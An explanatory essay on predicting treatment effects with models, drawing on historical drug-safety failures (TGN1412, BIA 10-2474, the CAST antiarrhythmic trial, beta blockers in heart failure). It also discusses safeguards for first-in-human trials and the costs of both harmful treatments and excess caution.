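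The theorem also allows the two worlds to differ in any way, and knowledge from related systems can rule out most of the differences. Parikh and colleagues show that if the effects of each hidden condition are known, the results of ordinary actions can sometimes be used to work out how common the conditions are, and so to predict the effects of untried actions. Suppose a low dose of the kidney drug causes nausea in 1% of patients with healthy kidneys and 21% of those with failing ones. If 7% of patients at the new hospital feel sick on the low dose, then 30% of them have failing kidneys, and the high dose would seriously harm 16.4%. Nobody at the new hospital has to take the high dose to find this out, but its effects on each group must already be known, perhaps from another hospital. If the low dose caused nausea equally often in both groups, the nausea rate would give no information about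 how many patients have failing kidneys.

A learner can also study failures that it did not cause. In *SAFER* (2026), by Qu, Huang and colleagues, partly trained driving programs and scripted mistakes cause simulated cars to crash, while an expert program records what it would have done at each moment. The world model learns from both the crashes and the expert program's records. Their system completed 95% of the routes in one standard driving simulator, the largest share of any system they compared. In medicine, animal studies and records of accidental overdoses could supply similar examples. A world model can learn from staged failures in a simulator only about dangers that the simulator contains.

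Laboratories can expose human heart or liver cells to drug concentrations they would never give a person, and clear signs of poisoning are a good reason to rule out the dose. A clean result is weaker evidence that the dose is safe, because a dish of cells lacks most of the body's organs and immune responses. Laboratory and animal tests did not adequately reveal the danger of TGN1412, an antibody that gravely injured its first volunteers in 2006.

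Actions whose effects remain uncertain after such tests can be tried on people in small steps. Parikh and colleagues propose limiting each experiment to a few units (in their simulations, vending machines), a fixed period and a maximum predicted loss. They prove that the real expected loss is at most this maximum plus an amount that grows with the model's errors on the tested actions. Exploration without these limits can end in bankruptcy, which a business cannot undo. The cap on predicted loss is least reliable where the model is most wrong, so a medical version would also need an early sign of harm that doctors can measure while the harm is still reversible. For example, doctors can stop a drug when liver enzymes rise in the blood, before the damage becomes permanent, but they cannot do this if the first dose triggers a fatal heart rhythm.

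## When the model is wrong: harmful treatments passed, useful ones barred

Doctors relied on models of the body long before anyone built them in software, and some were badly wrong. In three well-documented cases, a trusted prediction led people to give treatments that injured or killed patients or volunteers. In a fourth, a plausible prediction kept most doctors from using a life-saving type of drug for more than 20 years. These cases are famous because the predictions failed, so they can't be used to estimate how often that happens, but they show which errors went unnoticed and what would have caught them.

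### TGN1412

TGN1412 was an antibody that the company TeGenero developed to treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. It binds to CD28, a molecule on T cells, which are white blood cells that direct immune responses. A T cell normally needs signals through both its own receptor and CD28 to become active, but TGN1412 could activate T cells almost entirely through CD28. In rodents, antibodies of this kind mostly multiplied regulatory T cells, which restrain the immune system, so TeGenero expected the drug to be well tolerated.

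The company used monkeys to predict what the drug would do in people. This seemed a sound choice. As Emens, Butterfield and colleagues (2016) explain in *Cancer immunotherapy trials*, CD28 has the same sequence in macaques and humans, and TGN1412 binds to both equally strongly. According to Attarwala (2010), in *TGN1412*, the monkeys tolerated 50 mg per kilogram of body weight every week for four weeks. The first human dose can be derived from that figure:

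1. The highest dose without observed harm in monkeys was 50 mg/kg.
2. The standard conversion, which scales by body surface area, divides this by about 3.1 and gives a human equivalent of 16 mg/kg.
3. The usual tenfold safety margin reduces it to 1.6 mg/kg.
4. TeGenero went 16 times lower still, to 0.1 mg/kg.

The volunteers therefore received 1/500 of the monkeys' dose per kilogram. A safety margin like this mainly allows for people being more sensitive than monkeys to the same effect. It protects them much less if the drug does something in people that it doesn't do in monkeys at any dose.

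On 13 March 2006, six healthy men in London received the drug TGN1412 and two received a placebo, about ten minutes apart. *Revisiting CD28 Superagonist TGN1412 as Potential Therapeutic for Pediatric B Cell Leukemia* (Brown, 2018) reports that the first volunteer had a headache within 20 minutes, and that staff injected the last two after the first signs of a reaction had appeared. All six men given the drug developed a cytokine storm, a massive release of the chemical signals that drive inflammation, and their organs began to fail. All survived, but one spent four months in hospital and lost fingers and toes.

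The monkeys were a good model of CD28, the molecule TGN1412 targets, but the cells that carry it differ between macaques and humans. Effector memory T cells, which build up after infections, release inflammatory signals when activated. These cells keep their CD28 in humans but lose it as they mature in macaques, so TGN1412 had nothing to bind to on the monkeys' most dangerous cells. Laboratory rodents were also misleading, because they live in clean rooms, catch few infections and therefore have few of these cells.

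The difference in CD28 may be only part of the explanation. In *Living in LALA land*, Hale (2024) argues that researchers underestimated Fc receptors, molecules on other immune cells that bind to the stem of an antibody. TeGenero's researchers knew that TGN1412 needed its stem to make T cells multiply, because fragments without it had no effect. They had used a type of stem that many scientists thought harmless, although Hale and colleagues had reported in 1996 that an antibody with this stem triggered the release of inflammatory signals in patients. Scientists still don't know exactly which receptors were responsible.

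Some tests on human cells could have revealed the danger of TGN1412. Human blood cells did not react to the drug in an ordinary dish, because T cells circulating in the blood lose a low level of activation that they have in tissue. The blood cells did react when researchers later packed them closely together before adding the drug. From such tests, Emens and colleagues estimated that the smallest dose expected to have an effect was 1/200 of the dose the volunteers received.

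Before the trial began, TeGenero also had at least one test result that contradicted the monkey results. When its researchers exposed human T cells to TGN1412 fixed to a surface, the cells released large amounts of inflammatory signals. Hale writes that the figure reporting this result was missing from the version of the company's brochure that the public and the official expert panel saw, and that it took years of litigation to obtain it.

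A better animal model was also possible. Weißmüller, Kronhart and colleagues (2016), in *TGN1412 Induces Lymphopenia and Human Cytokine Release in a Humanized Mouse Model*, put human immune cells into mice and gave the mice 1.6 times the volunteers' dose, adjusted for body size. The mice released human inflammatory signals, and within two to six hours they were so ill that the researchers had to end the experiment. This test came ten years after the trial, when researchers knew what to look for, so it shows that a model could have caught the problem but not that anyone in 2006 would have picked the right one.

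### BIA 10-2474

Ten years after TGN1412, a volunteer died in a trial in Rennes that followed the rules of the time. The trial tested BIA 10-2474, a drug that the Portuguese company Bial hoped would relieve nerve pain. It blocks FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down one of the body's own cannabis-like substances. Companies had already developed about ten similar drugs. Several had proved disappointing as treatments, but none was known to damage the brain. The fullest account is the *Report by the Temporary Specialist Scientific Committee* (2016), written by independent experts appointed by ANSM, the French drug regulator.

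Bial tested the drug in mice, rats, dogs and monkeys. The committee calculated that the results supported human doses of up to 96 mg. Some animals died or suffered nerve damage, but only at very high doses, and the committee did not think this should have stopped the trial. Volunteers took single doses, starting at 0.25 mg and rising to 100 mg. A second series of groups took 2.5, 5, 10 or 20 mg daily for ten days. *Acute Neurologic Disorder from an Inhibitor of Fatty Acid Amide Hydrolase* (2016) reports that 84 volunteers had by then taken the drug without a severe adverse event. By the rule of three, that excludes a harm rate above 3.6%, but only if the next volunteers take the drug in the same way.

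The next group took 50 mg a day. On the evening of the fifth day, one of the six volunteers went to hospital. At eight the next morning, staff gave the other five their sixth dose without waiting for that volunteer's brain scan results. The volunteer died. Four of the other five developed symptoms including headaches, poor coordination and memory problems, and two of those four had not fully recovered when they left hospital, while the remaining volunteer had no symptoms.

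Since single doses of 100 mg had done no visible damage, 50 mg a day seemed safe as long as the body cleared most of each dose before the next one. If a drug has a half-life of $h$ hours and the daily dose is $D$, the amount in the body just after the $n$th dose is

$$D\,\frac{1-r^n}{1-r},\qquad r=2^{-24/h}$$

In volunteers who had taken a single 100 mg dose, the drug's half-life averaged about ten hours. At that rate, the amount in the body from taking 50 mg a day would level off at 62 mg, well below 100. But in some of the volunteers on 50 mg, blood levels were still rising slightly at the fifth and sixth doses, which doesn't fit a ten-hour half-life. If the drug's half-life in the brain were two days, for example, the fifth dose would bring the total to 141 mg.

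The committee thought the drug had probably built up in the brain and started to bind to molecules other than FAAH. BIA 10-2474 was unselective, inhibiting some other enzymes at 50 to 100 times the concentration needed to inhibit FAAH, while for a comparable Pfizer drug the ratio was about 14,000. BioCentury's *Team describes off-target effects of Bial's FAAH inhibitor* (2017) reports a later study in which the drug inhibited several lipases (enzymes that break down fats) that another FAAH inhibitor did not. Nobody has proved that these off-target effects caused the injuries.

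The best warning came from the trial's own data. Bial's animal results implied that it would take 10 to 40 mg to block FAAH completely in people, but in the volunteers 5 mg was almost enough. Higher doses could hardly block FAAH any further, but they could still affect other molecules. The planned maximum of 100 mg was now 20 times the dose that seemed necessary, yet nobody lowered it. The increase from 20 to 50 mg was also proportionally the largest in the repeated-dose series, and the latest drug-level measurements available at that point came from the 10 mg group.

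A statistical rule such as the continual reassessment method would probably not have helped, because it learns only from toxicities and none had occurred. Catching this error required a model that also used evidence short of toxicity, such as how strongly each dose blocked the enzyme and how quickly the drug left the body.

### The CAST trial

After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats that begin in the heart's lower chambers. Patients with many extra beats are more likely to die suddenly, and an extra beat can set off a fatal rhythm. Encainide and flecainide suppress extra beats, so many doctors expected these drugs to save lives.

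The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began testing this prediction in 1987. Its researchers first checked that a drug suppressed each patient's extra beats, then randomly assigned the patient to that drug or a placebo. The first step of the doctors' reasoning was therefore correct for everyone in the comparison. The table gives the final counts after an average follow-up of ten months, which Debra Echt and colleagues published in 1991.

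| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from any cause | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |
| Deaths from an irregular rhythm | 43 (5.7%) | 16 (2.2%) |

The drugs caused about one extra death for every 21 patients. The review *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports a 2.5-fold increase in all deaths and a 3.6-fold increase in deaths from irregular rhythms. Those ratios match the trial's first analysis, in 1989, but in the final counts they were 2.4 and 2.6. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that a follow-up trial of a third drug also ended early because of extra deaths and cardiac arrests.

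The prediction failed because the drugs slow electrical signals in the heart as well as suppressing extra beats. In heart muscle that is scarred or has a poor blood supply, this slowing can start the very rhythms the drugs were meant to prevent. The extra beats were also partly a sign of how badly the heart was damaged, and suppressing them did not repair the damage. A model could therefore forecast deaths accurately from the number of extra beats and still be wrong about what would happen when a drug removed them.

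Safety data from the early 1980s had already linked flecainide to dangerous rhythms, especially in patients with heart disease. But doctors were unlikely to notice the extra deaths in their own practice. Over ten months, a doctor with 21 such patients would expect 1.8 deaths with the drugs and 0.7 without them, and a heart attack could explain either number. Only a large comparison that counted deaths could show the difference.

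### Beta blockers in heart failure

In heart failure, the heart pumps too little blood, and the body responds by releasing adrenaline and related hormones that make the heart beat faster and harder. Beta blockers block the effect of these hormones, so doctors predicted that the drugs would make a failing heart worse, and textbooks listed heart failure as a reason not to use them.

Finn Waagstein and colleagues in Gothenburg reported in 1975 that seven patients with weakened heart muscle had improved on beta blockers. Few doctors followed their example. Large trials with enough deaths to settle the question arrived at the end of the 1990s:

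| Trial | Drug | Deaths on the drug | Deaths on placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIBIS-II (1999) | Bisoprolol | 156 of 1,327 (11.8%) | 228 of 1,320 (17.3%) |
| MERIT-HF (1999) | Metoprolol | 145 of 1,990 (7.3%) | 217 of 2,001 (10.8%) |
| COPERNICUS (2001) | Carvedilol | 130 of 1,156 (11.2%) | 190 of 1,133 (16.8%) |

Patients spent an average of ten to sixteen months in these trials. Simply adding the results of the three trials together gives a death rate of 9.6% on beta blockers and 14.3% on placebo, or one death prevented for every 22 patients treated. *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages*, a review of drug safety, describes the findings that brought beta blockers into wide use in heart failure as unexpected.

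The old model was right that a beta blocker can weaken the heart in the first days and weeks. Over months, however, the drugs reduce the damage that constant stimulation does to heart muscle, and the model's rollout was too short to include that damage.

There was reason for caution, though. In a 1990 trial of xamoterol, a related drug that partly stimulates the same receptors, about 9% of patients with severe heart failure died within 100 days, compared with about 4% on placebo. The successful trials included precautions against the short-term danger. CIBIS-II, for example, started patients on 1.25 mg of bisoprolol and raised the dose over several weeks towards 10 mg. Most patients could tolerate the drug if they began with a small dose, and researchers could find out that the long-term prediction was wrong only by giving patients the drug.

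### Safeguards for a wrong model

Researchers can limit the damage from a wrong prediction without knowing where the mistake is. European regulators wrote guidance on how to do this after TGN1412 and revised it after BIA 10-2474. David Jones of the UK regulator explained this at a conference summarised in *The Association for Human Pharmacology in the Pharmaceutical Industry London Meeting 2018*. The earlier version concentrated on the first single dose. *Safety of healthy subjects in first-in-human multiple-dose studies* notes that the revision also covers the first repeated doses, the stage at which the Rennes volunteer died.

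The revised version is the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017). The table compares its main recommendations with what happened in the repeated-dose part of the Rennes trial.

| | Rennes trial | 2017 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes a new dose first | The whole group at once | One person on the drug, and one on placebo if the trial uses it |
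| Drug levels reviewed before the next group, from 10 mg up | From two groups earlier | From the group immediately before, with few exceptions |
| When dosing stops | After severe intolerance in four of the eight volunteers | After one serious reaction, or severe but non-serious reactions in two people |
| Highest dose | 100 mg, from animal data | Generally within the range where the drug has its intended effect |

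Treating one person before the others is called sentinel dosing, and how much it helps depends on how common the harm is. Suppose six people are due to take a dose that injures a fraction $p$ of those who take it, and injuries appear before the next person's turn. If all six take it together, the expected number of injuries is $6p$. If one goes first and the other five follow only if that person is unharmed, it is $p+(1-p)\times 5p$. If they go one at a time and the trial stops at the first injury, it is $1-(1-p)^6$.

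| Share of people the dose injures | All together | One first, then five | One at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 40% | 2.4 | 1.6 | 0.95 |
| 5% | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.26 |

TGN1412 resembled the case in the first row. It injured everyone who received it, and symptoms began within the hour, so waiting a day after dosing the first volunteer would have spared the other five. Dosing a sentinel volunteer first makes almost no difference for a harm that affects one person in 20.

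Sentinel dosing also fails if the wait is too short. In Rennes, one person on the drug went first in each single-dose group. Staggering only the first day's doses in the 50 mg group would not have revealed the danger, because the illness began on the fifth day. The first person would have had to start at least five days before the others.

The choice of starting dose can also protect people. The European Medicines Agency asks researchers to estimate both the lowest dose likely to have any effect in a person, called the minimal anticipated biological effect level, and the dose that would produce the intended effect. Healthy volunteers should normally start below the intended-effect dose, and the more doubtful the animal results are, the stronger the case for starting near the minimal level. Safety margins then reduce the dose further.

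A minimal-effect dose still comes from a model that can be wrong. The ordinary blood-cell test would have given a misleadingly high figure for TGN1412. But to set a dose this way, researchers need to predict only the dose at which the drug begins to act, not every way it could do harm. When TGN1412 returned to human trials under a new name, the first dose was 1,000 times lower than in 2006. Brown reports that it caused no release of inflammatory signals and raised a signal that restrains the immune system.

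Stopping rules need even less knowledge, but somebody has to decide whether the drug caused the illness. Under the 2017 guidance, one serious reaction is enough to stop a trial if the drug is at least a possible cause. In Rennes, the staff did not at first connect the first volunteer's illness with the drug. By the time that volunteer fell ill, all six had taken five doses, so a stricter rule might have prevented only part of the damage.

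None of these measures works well against slow harm. Attarwala describes fialuridine, a drug for hepatitis B that animals had tolerated at 100 times the human dose. In an early study, 43 patients took it for two or four weeks, and the first review of the results found no sign of liver damage. In the 13th week of a longer trial, one patient's liver began to fail and the researchers stopped the drug for everyone. Seven more patients still developed severe liver damage. Five died and two needed transplants. Researchers later found that woodchucks with hepatitis B became ill on the drug from about the 12th week, so a longer animal study could have revealed the delayed harm that the cautious human trials missed.

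The safeguards for first-in-human trials would not have caught the harm from the heart-rhythm drugs either. The deaths were too few and too ordinary for any single one to raise suspicion. Detecting the harm required a placebo group and regular comparisons of the two groups' death rates, which is how CAST ended early.

### The dispute over mechanistic reasoning

All four predictions came from mechanistic reasoning, or inferring what a treatment will do from knowledge of how the body works. Evidence-based medicine, a movement that ranks types of evidence by how much doctors should trust them, puts this kind of reasoning well below randomised trials.

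The philosopher Jeremy Howick uses the heart-rhythm drugs to defend that ranking. A mechanism is a chain of steps, and confidence in it falls with each one. Five independent steps that are each 90% certain have only a 59% chance of all being right. Even if every step is right, the chain describes only one way the treatment affects survival, and the drugs in CAST killed people in a different way.

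Bennett Holman disagrees that this case gives a good reason to prefer statistics to mechanisms. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias* sets out Holman's view that it is mainly a case of sponsorship bias, since drug companies' financial interests distorted the evidence on these drugs. Holman has a point, because the early data on dangerous rhythms were also evidence about mechanisms, and doctors who weighed them fairly would have had more doubts. But only a count of deaths could show whether the drugs prevented more deaths than they caused.

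The best argument for mechanistic reasoning is that nobody can design a trial without it. Someone has to choose the drug, the dose, the patients and how long to follow them. The CAST researchers recruited people with frequent extra beats because of a theory about what those beats do. The beta-blocker trials began with small doses because researchers predicted from physiology that patients might get worse at first. Before a drug's first human trial, there are no human results to rank above evidence about its mechanism. Federica Russo and Jon Williamson went further in 2007, arguing that medicine needs evidence of both a mechanism and a statistical difference to establish causation.

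Applying a trial's results also requires a theory of whom they apply to. CAST studied patients who had had a heart attack, most of them recently. Only 19% had had an angioplasty and another 19% bypass surgery, the two usual ways to restore the heart's blood supply. According to *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias*, guideline writers extended the ban to related drugs and to all other structural heart disease without relevant data. Whether that was right depends on whether the mechanism that caused harm in CAST also operates in those hearts.

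Both sides are right about different decisions. Researchers need knowledge of mechanisms to decide what to test and how carefully to begin. But that knowledge is a poor basis for giving a drug to hundreds of thousands of people when researchers could run a trial and count the deaths. It is an equally poor basis for refusing to run the trial, as beta blockers show.

### The cost of excess caution

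Per patient, withholding beta blockers did about as much harm as giving the heart-rhythm drugs. Each caused roughly one extra death for every 21 or 22 patients within about a year. If 100,000 people like those in the beta-blocker trials went without beta blockers, about 4,600 more would die over the length of a trial.

Such deaths attract much less attention. A heart failure patient's death without a beta blocker looks like the natural course of the disease, whereas the cause is obvious when a volunteer collapses after an injection. The error is also hard to correct. The learner in the earlier example wrongly believes that dose 3 is lethal, so it never gives the dose and never finds out that it is wrong.

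The avoidable delay was the time between the first encouraging results and a serious attempt to check them. Trials were still necessary and would have taken years even if doctors had been enthusiastic from the start, so it would be unfair to blame the false alarm for every death before 1999.

The reaction to CAST may have been a smaller false alarm. After the trial, doctors moved many patients from flecainide to another class of rhythm drugs, which *Flecainide in Ventricular Arrhythmias* notes have numerous side effects. Recent reviews that criticise the wider ban are right that data on flecainide's danger in other damaged hearts are lacking, but this does not show that the drug is safe in them. Without a trial in those patients, nobody knows whether the ban has caused or prevented deaths.

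After the death in Rennes, US regulators examined whether the cause of the danger applied to other FAAH inhibitors. They concluded that the toxicity was unique to BIA 10-2474, according to CenterWatch's *FDA finds U.S. drugs related to French BIA 10-2474 do not pose*. The FDA then worked with companies on how to continue with the related drugs and inform trial participants of the risks.

Safeguards also take time, though often little. The Rennes trial had already lasted six months and was to include six repeated-dose groups. Letting one person in each group finish the ten-day course before the others began would have added about two months in total. That is a minor delay for a possible painkiller tested on healthy people, but two months matter far more to patients with a fatal disease and no other treatment. The European Medicines Agency therefore accepts that a very low starting dose may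 not be appropriate for some patients, since a dose too small to work exposes them to a trial with no chance of benefit.

Barring a treatment does less damage if those who bar it state what evidence would reverse the decision. Results from seven patients in Gothenburg could not prove that beta blockers save lives, but they were enough to justify a larger trial with small starting doses and close monitoring.
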